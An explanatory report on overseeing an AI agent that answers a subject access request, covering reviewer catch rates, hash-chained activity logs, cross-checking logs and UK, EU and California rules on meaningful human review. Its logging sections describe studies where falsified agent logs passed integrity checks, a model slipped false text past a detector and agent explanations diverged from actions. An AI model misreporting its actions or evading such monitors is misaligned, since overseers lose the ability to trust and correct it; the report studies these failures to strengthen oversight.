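Suppose the agent mislabels 3 per cent of the 1,200 messages, which is 36 errors. Before the specialist starts, a colleague picks 40 other messages, confirms that their labels are correct, changes those labels and keeps a list. The specialist reviews everything as usual and catches 26 of the 40. The calculation is:

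1. Her catch rate is 26 ÷ 40, or 65 per cent. Because 40 is a small number, the 95 per cent range is about 50 to 78 per cent.
2. At a rate of 65 per cent, she misses 35 per cent of the agent's 36 errors, or about 13.
3. At 78 per cent she misses about 8, and at 50 per cent she misses 18.

Between about 8 and 18 real errors therefore remain after a specialist has checked every message.

This assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the colleague changes labels at random, he may mark a lunch order as legal advice, which anyone would notice, and the specialist's catch rate will look too high. Planting mistakes the agent made in earlier requests would be more realistic. Planting also raises the number of wrong labels from 36 to 76, and a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes may become more careful than usual.

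Software must restore the correct labels on all 40 messages before release, including the 14 she missed. Otherwise the test could send Prosser a colleague's medical details.

In practice the firm would not know that the agent had made 36 errors, but it could estimate the number. If the specialist corrected 23 real errors and her catch rate was 65 per cent, there were probably about 35 originally (23 ÷ 0.65), so about 12 remain. Given the range for her catch rate, the number remaining could be from about 6 to 23.

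One overall rate can hide a weakness. She might catch 18 of 20 messages about the wrong Helen but only 8 of 20 privilege errors, which is also 26 of 40 overall. The firm should then get help with privilege. It should also count the correct labels she changes. If she changed the labels on 2 per cent of the 1,164 messages the agent had labelled correctly, she would add about 23 errors, as many as she had removed.

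### Which remedies are likely to help

**The specialist can label messages before seeing the agent's answers**, so that the agent doesn't influence her. Seeing the answers may also reduce her effort. In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But if she labelled all 1,200 messages herself, the agent would save her little time. She could instead label only a random sample this way, along with the messages where a mistake would do most harm.

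If two specialists reviewed each sensitive message, each caught 65 per cent of the errors and their misses were unrelated, about 12 per cent of the errors, or four of the 36, would get past both. But they would probably find the same messages difficult. If half the errors were easy and each specialist caught 95 per cent of them, while the other half were hard and each caught 35 per cent, each would still catch 65 per cent overall, but about eight errors would get past both.

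Someone must also settle disagreements between the two specialists. In Roitblat and colleagues' study, the two new teams disagreed about 1,487 of 5,000 documents, and a senior lawyer had to decide each one. At that rate, 1,200 messages would produce about 360 disagreements. The firm could limit double review to health information, possible privilege and messages about other people. It should not show the second specialist the first one's decisions.

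**Source passages beside each label** save the specialist from hunting for evidence. The law students' results are encouraging, but no group saw the assistant's verdicts without quotations, so the benefit may not have come from the passages. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested written explanations on questions from an American law-school admission test. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only its answer got the question right 27.5 per cent of the time. Those who also saw its explanation were right 47.5 per cent of the time, which is still less than half. A quoted passage also cannot show the specialist a name that the agent overlooked elsewhere in the message.

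At Clayton Utz's rate of 60 documents an hour, the specialist would need 20 hours to check 1,200 messages. She would need about 56 hours at 21.5 documents an hour, the average for volunteers in a legal search evaluation that Roitblat and colleagues describe. If she had only two working days, she would have to check 80 an hour. These rates don't show which pace is safe, because emails vary in length and difficulty. The firm could compare her catch rates at different speeds and keep her free of other work while she reviews.

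If the agent has treated every email copied to a lawyer as privileged, correcting the labels one by one wastes hours and doesn't fix the cause. A specialist with authority to reject a whole batch could first check a random 100 messages and send the batch back if seven or more labels were wrong. If she noticed every error in the sample, she would reject about 3 per cent of batches with a 3 per cent error rate and almost 90 per cent of those with a 10 per cent error rate.

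If the specialist noticed only 65 per cent of the errors, she would reject the worse batch slightly less than half the time. She should therefore read this sample slowly, without seeing the agent's labels. The rule also has to apply when the deadline is close.

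## What activity logs can prove

When Prosser complains in May that a message is missing, the specialist may not remember why she withheld one email out of thousands. The activity log may then be the firm's only detailed account of what happened in January. How much it can prove depends on what the firm recorded at the time and who recorded it.

### What an entry should contain

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, expects logs of an AI system's important actions to include "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) quotes this requirement and proposes a fuller format that adds the version of the agent's software, the accountable owner, the model the software requested and the model that ran. The two models can differ because a provider may use one name for several successive versions.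 Kainan and Hershman work for the software company JFrog and do not report results from using the format.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance that a compliance log should also record how sensitive the data were and whether the action complied with the organisation's rules. Software should write each entry when the event happens, because an account written at the end of the work depends on what someone can still reconstruct.

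Two more fields, the case number and the policy version, proved important in a system that checks the identity of applicants for an American credit product. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) report in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that the system's first logs were good enough for fixing software faults, but auditors could not tell which entries belonged to which applicant. The developers then added a case number to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every existing tool, and auditors could now reconstruct any case from its number.

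The policy version matters because rules change while work is in progress. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but nobody had yet approved the new document for the agents' use, so the agents kept applying the old rule. Internal auditors noticed this after the system's monitoring missed it. As part of the remedy, the system records the time of each policy lookup, the document's identifier and a hash of the version.

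For the main search in Prosser's case, the firm's log could contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 212, 20 January, 10:04:17 |
| Case and purpose | Case 014, subject access request |
| Agent and model | Records agent 3.2, model version 5.1 |
| Acting for | The privacy manager, under access grant 31 |
| Exact query | "Prosser" or "Helen" or "Hels", in the nine mailboxes and chats listed in grant 31, from her first day to 12 January |
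| Records returned | 4,000 messages, with a list of their reference numbers |
| Policy version | Access request procedure, version 7 |
| Approver | The privacy manager, 19 January, 16:20 |
| Decision | Approved after he removed "HP" |
| Outcome | Completed, with results from all nine mailboxes |

With this entry, the firm can start to answer Prosser's complaint. If the message she remembers is not among the 4,000 reference numbers, the search missed it. Otherwise, the firm can look up the specialist's decision on it. The log entry for that decision needs to include both the agent's label and the specialist's, or nobody will know whether the specialist corrected the agent or agreed with it.

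### How a hash chain exposes changes

Once Prosser has complained, someone at the firm might be tempted to alter the log to make the firm look better. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Haber and Stornetta devised the method to time-stamp documents, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), and developers now apply it to AI agents.

In a chain, software calculates each entry's hash, a code that changes if the content does, from the entry itself and the hash before it:

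h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i−1) is the previous entry's hash. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose that in May someone edits the privacy manager's approval to add that he first read a sample of the messages the search had not returned. The codes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Hash in January | Hash recalculated after the edit |
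|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent proposes the search | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. The privacy manager approves it | b940 | 2fa6 |
| 3. The agent runs it | 0d5b | e813 |

1. If the editor changes only the text of entry 2, it no longer produces b940, so a check fails there.
2. If the editor also replaces b940 with 2fa6, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because its hash was based on b940.
3. If the editor recalculates entry 3 as well, the whole chain passes. The only remaining sign is that the latest hash is now e813 instead of 0d5b.

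The last kind of change can be detected only if someone outside the firm, such as a time-stamping service or the firm's solicitors, received 0d5b in January. They could learn nothing about Prosser from the code. The firm should send the latest hash after each approval or at least once a day, because an editor could still rewrite anything added since the last one was sent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without an outside copy, anyone checking the log still has to trust the organisation that runs it.

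Some chains also use a secret key, so that nobody without it can calculate a valid hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that one such chain exposed all 500 test alterations, which included changed, deleted and reordered entries. But the firm would probably hold the key to its own log, so it could alter entries and recalculate the hashes. The test did not cover removing the newest entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check. The outside copy would reveal that too.

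### What an intact log can leave out

A hash chain protects only the entries that the software writes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the software that runs an agent keeps a false log. They gave one such program a hash chain, then made the program leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed every check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the false entries after the program wrote them.

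Dai and colleagues also found gaps in the logs that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those that requested several actions at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 runs out of one set of 28, and the logs still looked complete. The researchers also had an AI model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and a second model reached the same conclusion.

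Activity logs in commercial products can have gaps too. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a gap, since fixed, in the records of files that Microsoft's AI assistant had opened.

An accurate approval entry also doesn't prove that the account holder gave the approval or reviewed the request. The firm's log shows that someone using the privacy manager's account approved the search at 16:20. If it also shows that the approval screen opened eight seconds earlier, the approver can hardly have studied the proposed terms and the counts for nine mailboxes. But if the screen was open for 20 minutes, the approver may have been reading or talking on the phone.

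### Comparing two logs

To find missing log entries, the firm needs a second record that the agent's software does not write. The mail server can provide one, because every search the agent makes of staff mail goes through it.

The firm should first decide exactly what it wants to prove. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a general claim such as "a person approves every search". A checkable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm could claim that every mail search the agent ran for case 014 between 12 and 22 January had prior approval for its exact terms, mailboxes and dates, as version 7 of the procedure requires. Zhao's three verdicts would then apply as follows:

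| Verdict | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | The mail server recorded a search by the agent, and the complete approval log contains no approval for it |
| Supported | The mail server's log covers every search, and each one matches an earlier approval |
| Undecidable | A necessary record is missing, such as the approval log for the hour before a search |

Zhao proves that the agent's log cannot support such a claim by itself if the agent's software can leave actions out. The log would be identical whether the agent ran only approved searches in January or also ran an unapproved search that its software did not log. A rule that uses only that log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. A hash chain doesn't help, because the missing search was never part of it.

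The firm has to check the agent's log and the server's log against each other. If the server recorded a search that is missing from the agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete. If the agent logged a search that never reached the server, the search either failed or did not happen. The firm could use the second check to catch software that searches only eight of nine approved mailboxes but logs all nine.

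Dai and colleagues tested a similar comparison on coding agents. They recorded the traffic between each agent's software and its model, and the programs that ran on the machine. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. On 84 unaltered logs, it raised no false alarms about added or changed content. It reported omissions in 15 of those logs, and these were real gaps left by SWE-agent.

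But an attacker who knew the rules could exploit a weakness in them. A model instructed to add false text succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same log. Dai and colleagues repaired the rule, and the model then failed in all 50 attempts. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so a search that runs for days may leave other kinds of gap. The firm would also need different people to control the two logs, since an administrator with access to both could alter them to match.

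### Actions and stated reasons

Kainan and Hershman would include in the log a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task. This text can help a reviewer understand what the agent was trying to do, but it is weaker evidence than a record of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent writes that it read all 310 of the line manager's messages from the grievance months and found 60 about Prosser. The hash chain would prove only that the model produced that sentence. If the mail server's records show that the agent opened only 40 of the messages, it cannot have done what it described.

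A model may also report its actions accurately but explain them incompletely. The agent may say it marked an email as privileged because a solicitor received it, when a footer containing the word "confidential" also affected the result. The mail server's log cannot confirm or rule out the footer's effect.

Readers easily confuse an agent's own words with evidence from other sources. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to explain what had happened in a run and to quote the passages they relied on. The models overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's words by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. When the log contained a fabricated sentence, one model repeated it as the agent's report in all 14 runs.

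The firm should therefore keep the agent's stated reasons in a separate field and label them as such. For a decision to withhold something, the firm should also record the specialist's reason. Her reason may be incomplete too, but she can answer questions about it and the firm can hold her accountable for it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the systems after they go on sale and while they are in use. The Act does not specify a format or fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. A system could therefore comply without recording every detail that appears in the entry for Prosser's search.

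Article 19 requires the provider, which supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other law, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial firms can keep the logs with records they already have to maintain.

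None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, they begin on 2 August 2028.

Prosser's former employer is British, and finding records for an access request is not obviously a high-risk use. The employer has a more immediate reason to keep a log, because the accountability principle in data protection law requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The principle does not list log fields either, but a firm that cannot say what it searched will struggle to show that the search was reasonable.

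### What people can learn about who read their data

The log is itself personal data. The entry for the main search identifies the privacy manager and contains Prosser's name, and the list of messages shows which colleagues wrote about her. In *Case C-579/21* (*Pankki S*, 2023), the EU Court of Justice considered how much of this kind of information people can see.

The case began with a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that someone with his surname owed money to a customer he advised, and that its internal auditors had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest. It refused to name the employees.

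The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. A log can also show how often and how intensively staff consulted the data, which helps a person judge whether the stated purpose is true. But he had no general right to the employees' names. An organisation must reveal names only if they are essential for the person to exercise their data protection rights, and it must take the employees' own rights into account. A person who still doubts the explanation can complain to the regulator, which can demand the information.

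British courts may take a 2023 European judgment into account but do not have to follow it. Under its reasoning, Helen Marsh in accounts could ask when and why the firm had consulted her data. The log might show that the agent opened a message about her diabetes while searching for another Helen. The firm could explain this only if it had logged the case number or purpose with each message the agent opened.

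The court protected employees' names because employees have privacy rights. It did not decide what a person may learn about an AI agent, but those privacy rights are no reason to conceal that software read the data. The court also repeated that people can ask which specific recipients received their data. Employees who follow their employer's instructions do not count as recipients, but the model provider probably does because it is an outside company.

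### How much to keep, and for how long

A fuller log makes it easier to investigate a complaint but exposes more people's data. Kainan and Hershman want the log to be as complete as the software allows, including the results of each tool call. In Prosser's case, including those results would copy thousands of staff messages into the log. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and retention. Microsoft 365's main audit log omits the text of Copilot prompts and responses for privacy and security reasons, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*.

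The firm can log a reference number and a hash for each message and keep the text in the mail archive. It can later use the hash to confirm that the archived message is the one the agent read. If someone deletes the message from the archive, the firm cannot recover it from the hash.

Hash chains also make deletion harder, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. To avoid this, the firm could keep personal details in a separate file and put only the file's hash in the chain. It could then delete the file on schedule without breaking the chain. For short details such as a diagnosis, the software should add a secret random value before calculating the hash. Otherwise someone could hash a list of common illnesses and look for a match.

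Data protection law does not set a fixed retention period for activity logs. If the firm deleted entries after 90 days, the record of the search on 20 January would be gone before Prosser complained in May. The firm could keep the full entries until it has dealt with any complaint or legal claim, then keep only the dates, decisions and hashes for a further period.

Legal privilege also limits how much detail the firm should log, as CIPL warned. A specialist who withholds an email could log the reason as "legal advice, see note 17" and keep the explanation, such as "solicitor thinks the overtime claim would succeed", in a restricted note. *Agent Flight Recorder* supports this separation by encrypting the log's contents and letting its operator disclose selected events.

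With the note's hash in the chain, the firm could prove, without revealing the reason, that the specialist had written one down in January. But nobody could judge whether the reason was good without seeing the note or the email. The firm should therefore decide in advance who may open such notes, for example a lawyer who did not work on the request.

### Whether anyone reads the log

Reading a log is a poor way to tell whether someone has falsified it. Dai and colleagues gave 20 volunteers copies of agents' logs, some with one careful alteration, and had three people judge each copy. By majority vote, they identified 37 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. One AI model identified 49 per cent and wrongly suspected 5 per cent. Another identified 85 per cent but wrongly suspected 42 per cent of the unaltered copies. Software should therefore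 compare the agent's log with the mail server's for every request.

People are more useful for reconstructing a whole case. Someone who did not work on Prosser's request could try to establish from the log alone what the agent searched, who approved it, which policy version applied and why the specialist withheld each message. If they can't, the firm learns which fields or links are missing before it needs them to answer a complaint.

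Guda and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete record may document a wrong decision. In Prosser's case, the log could accurately record three search terms, an approval and 4,000 results without showing that "the situation downstairs" should have been a term. The reviewer would also need to read some of the messages, including a sample of those the search did not return.

The firm can estimate how many requests to reconstruct. If the logs for four of its 40 requests in a year have serious gaps, a random sample of five has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of ten has a 70 per cent chance. Requests from people in a dispute with the firm deserve extra checks because a missing entry is more likely to matter in those cases.

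The firm should also check that its reviewers are paying attention. The log system can record who opens each case and when, which will show if nobody has looked for months. Opening a file does not prove that someone read it, so a manager could give the reviewer a copy of the log in which one approval is dated after the search it was supposed to authorise. If the reviewer signs it off, the firm needs to change how it does these reviews. The false date must never enter the real log.

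## What the law asks of the person in charge, and who answers for errors

Data protection law makes the firm answerable for mistakes, even if the activity log shows that the privacy manager approved the search and that the specialist withheld an email. Other rules determine when a person must take part in a decision and what that person needs in order to do so properly.

### The controller's duty to comply and to show it

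Article 5(2) of the UK GDPR makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles and requires it to be able to show that it does. Under Article 24, it must also put suitable technical and organisational measures in place and update them when necessary. The EU's GDPR contains the same two articles. If the firm sent Prosser all her data but could not explain how it had searched for it, the firm would still have failed to show that it complied.

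The firm keeps these duties when it uses an agent. An agent is software, so it cannot owe Prosser any duties, and its vendor is normally a processor that acts on the firm's instructions. The consultancy Thoughtworks advises product managers that an organisation remains accountable as controller for what agents do with personal data on its behalf. If a vendor used Prosser's messages to improve its own product, it would become the controller for that use, and the firm would have to explain why it had allowed this.

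The firm will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks its processing creates and how it will reduce them. The law requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. According to a Mondaq article on internal investigations, this will commonly apply when an organisation uses AI on large or sensitive datasets, such as the nine staff mailboxes. The firm would have to revise the assessment if the IT department connected another archive or switched on a new feature.

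The same article warns that an organisation is more open to challenge if it cannot reconstruct the prompts, settings and review steps behind a result. Those records may also contain personal data, so after receiving her package, Prosser could send a second request for every prompt that staff had typed about her.

### When a person has to decide

Articles 5(2) and 24 do not require a person to make any particular decision. The rules on automated decisions come closer to requiring this but cover only decisions with serious effects on someone.

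Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Green observed that an organisation might try to avoid such a rule by adding a person who merely confirms the result.

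The EU Court of Justice made that harder on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman might not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty under these rules to tell her.

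So an automated result can still fall under Article 22 even when a human step follows it. Like *Pankki S*, the judgment does not bind British courts. Amendments to the EU's GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's own Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change does not apply to decisions made before that date. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use health data or other especially sensitive information.

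Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
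- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The person must do this before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how they took part. The ICO gives the example of an employer whose clocking-in system flags repeated lateness. If a personnel manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, the manager's involvement is meaningful.

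The draft also limits what organisations can claim for CIPL's "human as architect". Designing a system does not count as involvement in its later decisions, because the design is done before anyone knows whom those decisions will affect. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough either, because they leave some decisions unchecked. An expert who wrote standing rules and sampled the results each month would therefore leave most individual decisions automated. That could still be lawful in the UK, but the organisation would have to provide the safeguards for any significant decisions.

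The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026. Hogan Lovells reported that the final version was expected in summer, but the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still describes the text as a draft under consultation. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Elser's *California's ADMT Regulations*. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis (Faegre Drinker,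 2025).

A business that meets these conditions avoids the duties that come with automated decisions, as the National Law Review explains. This gives it a financial reason to appoint a reviewer, and the conditions are meant to prevent it from appointing one in name only. A reviewer who saw only a score or label would fail the second condition if other relevant information existed.

### Whether Prosser's request involves such a decision

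Finding a message is not usually a decision about Prosser. The ICO's draft describes a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. Its software only applies a rule that a person set, so it makes no decision. By the same reasoning, an agent that runs the privacy manager's approved search terms makes no decision when it misses 600 messages. An agent that reads messages and judges which ones concern Prosser is closer to making a decision, because it evaluates personal information.

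Withholding a message is more clearly a decision, because the ICO's definition covers any conclusion, reached after analysis, that may engage a person's rights. It is arguable whether it is also a *significant* decision. Withholding limits what Prosser receives under a legal right, but the firm could reply that she still has the same right and can enforce it. The ICO's examples of legal effects, such as refusing a visa or imposing a fine, do not settle the point.

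The effect on the requester's circumstances may matter more. Withholding an email that would support her employment claim could affect her finances, but withholding a colleague's lunch order could not. The ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently tell such cases apart to apply the safeguards to all of them. The firm would be prudent to do this, or to have the specialist decide on every message the agent proposes to withhold. If the specialist checked only a sample, the unchecked decisions would count as automated under the ICO's draft guidance.

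Some of the messages may describe Prosser's health. A significant automated decision that used this data would need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition together with a contract or legal authority. This makes a setting like MineOS's Autopilot riskier for a personnel dispute than for a customer's loyalty account.

The same doubt about legal effects would arise under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. If withholding information had a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, under *SCHUFA* it would also be risky for the specialist to follow the agent's labels almost automatically. California's rules are easier to apply because they cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Answering an access request falls outside them, even if no person takes part.

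None of these rules clearly requires a person to approve the search. The firm's reason for requiring approval is its general duty to use suitable measures and show that they work.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act describes in more detail what an overseer needs, but only for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

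Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not mention time, though a reviewer with too little time could hardly have the necessary support.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, and how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer must finish in a day. The experiments on warnings and training suggest that awareness alone will prevent few errors.

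Like the Act's logging duties, these oversight duties will not apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. They were delayed because technical standards were late and progress in setting up national authorities was slow. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not count on more time.

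A high-risk system already in service before the deadline comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union applies this test to each type and model, so a company could buy another copy of an unchanged model in 2028 without triggering the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Every deployer, whatever the risk class of its system, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, taking account of their knowledge and the people the system affects. Since the July amendments, the Act has stated explicitly that deployers do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

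### Why the search tool may not be high-risk

Suppose the firm opened an office in Dublin and used the same agent for access requests there. Annex III of the EU AI Act exhaustively lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and answering access requests is not one of them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the system's intended purpose as decisive. A provider cannot make a high-risk system low-risk just by requiring a person to take part.

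The closest use on the list is monitoring or evaluating workers, because the agent reads staff mail. The European Commission's draft would exclude a tool that an employer uses only to meet an external legal obligation, as long as the employer does not also use it to assess individuals. The director who asked the agent which colleagues had taken Prosser's side would be using it to assess individuals, since the draft counts patterns of interaction with colleagues as behaviour. By giving the tool this new purpose, the firm could also take on the legal duties of a provider, which are heavier than a deployer's.

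Search tools may fall outside the high-risk class even in areas that Annex III covers. A provider can exempt a system that only prepares for an assessment, and the draft's examples include indexing and searching. A benefits office could perhaps use an exempt agent to retrieve a claimant's documents. If the agent recommended refusing the claim, its work would no longer be preparatory. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" would probably not qualify for the separate exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

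A provider also cannot use these exemptions for a system that profiles people, or split one high-risk agent into several parts that look harmless. The Commission would assess linked agents together if they served a high-risk purpose as a group. Its guidelines are not binding, and the final version was due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

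### Meta's automated privacy reviews

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and began to rebuild its privacy programme, partly to comply with the settlement. Staff reviewed new products and features for privacy risks before launch. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in May 2025, product teams would instead fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system, which would identify risks and set requirements.

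Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. A former Meta director of responsible innovation told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer does not judge them mainly on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed important problems.

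This disagreement is partly about who decides that a product is low-risk. If a team's own answers determine whether a person reviews its product, a team that misunderstands a risk may also prevent the review that would have caught it. An agent that chooses its own approval tier creates the same problem. Meta could test for this by having experts review a random sample of the products the system passed.

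In October 2025 Meta cited a shift to AI when it cut jobs in a compliance team, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025). The team belonged to the organisation that had rebuilt the privacy programme after the settlement. Meta declined to say how many people it had dismissed or how many still worked on privacy compliance. It said the changes reflected the maturity of its programme and that it was maintaining high standards. Neither the cuts nor Meta's statements show whether automated reviews miss more risks than the earlier reviews did.

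Bloomberg Government reports that there is little precedent for how regulators treat automated tools at a company under such an order. Stacey Brandenburg, a privacy lawyer it interviewed, expects the duties to stay with the company rather than pass to the tool's vendor. The rules on automated decisions would not help much here, because a product review is not a decision about a particular person, even if a mistake in it later affects millions of people.

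### One wrongful disclosure and one missed record

Suppose Prosser's package contains two mistakes. It includes a message about the dispatch rota that also mentions a colleague's cancer treatment. The agent did not mark that sentence, the specialist overlooked it and the privacy manager sent it. The package also omits the messages about "the situation downstairs", because nobody made that phrase a search term.

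The law treats these mistakes differently. The disclosure is a personal data breach even if the firm was careful. The firm must report it to the ICO within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the colleague if the risk to him is high. If the disclosure broke data protection law and harmed him, he can claim compensation unless the firm proves that it was in no way responsible.

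The firm is in breach over the missing messages only if its search was not reasonable and proportionate. That would depend on what the firm knew in January and what it checked. Prosser could complain to the ICO or ask a court to order the firm to comply.

The firm could divide responsibility for the two mistakes like this:

| Who | Colleague's treatment disclosed | Grievance messages missed |
|---|---|---|
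| Approver (the privacy manager) | Any release check he skipped, but not a second reading of every message | Approving the terms without asking what else people called Prosser, if he had the time and test results to judge them |
| Specialist | Overlooking the sentence, if she had time to read the whole message | Nothing, unless messages she did read pointed to the missing ones |
| System owner | Putting the agent into use without testing how often it missed health details | An approval screen without results, and no sample of the unreturned messages |
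| Vendor | A redaction tool that did not perform as the contract promised | Usually nothing, but a fault if the software skipped an approved mailbox |
| Controller (the firm) | The breach as a whole, to the colleague and the ICO | The search as a whole, to Prosser and the ICO |

The first three rows of the table concern responsibility inside the firm. An employee who makes an honest mistake does not become the controller. The table includes the system owner because the privacy manager could otherwise be blamed for other people's design choices.

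The vendor answers to the firm under their contract. The colleague could claim directly from the vendor only if it had broken a duty that the law places on processors or had ignored the firm's lawful instructions. Mondaq warns that vendors' standard terms may not suit such sensitive data or give an organisation the evidence it needs of the vendor's controls. The firm should negotiate those terms before it connects the agent to staff mail. A good contract may help the firm recover money from the vendor later, but it is not a defence against the colleague's claim.

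### When a signature is not enough

A signature shows at most that someone accepted a result. The table applies the three descriptions of a proper reviewer to a specialist review with something missing. The ICO's and California's descriptions apply only to significant decisions, and the AI Act's only to high-risk systems, but each is a useful standard for the firm's own process.

| What is missing | Example | ICO's draft | California's rules | EU AI Act |
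|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The specialist has four hours for 1,200 messages, or 12 seconds each | She cannot properly consider the data behind each decision | She cannot analyse the output with other relevant information | She lacks the necessary support |
| Knowledge | An office manager covers for her and does not know when legal advice is privileged | He lacks suitable training | He does not know how to interpret the agent's labels | He lacks competence and training |
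| Power to refuse | A director has ordered that the package go out today, whatever she finds | She has no authority to alter the decision | She has no authority to change it | She has no authority and cannot override the output |

The time row involves the most interpretation, because none of the three sets a minimum review time. Twelve seconds may be enough to review a lunch order but not a long email that may contain legal advice. The firm would need evidence that its reviewers catch errors at the pace it sets, such as results from tests with planted mistakes.

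A reviewer can also lack the power to refuse when nobody has given an improper order. Deng and colleagues found workflows that continued after a person chose "Reject". A reviewer using one of those workflows would have formal authority but no influence over the outcome. Under the ICO's draft, reviewers should have both.

The consequences of failing to meet these requirements depend on the law. In the UK, the organisation would have to treat a significant decision as automated and provide the safeguards required for automated decisions. A Californian business would lose its exemption, and a deployer of a high-risk system would breach Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act once that duty applies.

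The privacy manager's approval of the search probably falls outside all three, but it still matters under Article 5(2), because the firm would rely on it to show that the search was reasonable. A log entry showing that the manager approved the search in eight seconds will support Prosser's complaint better than the firm's defence.
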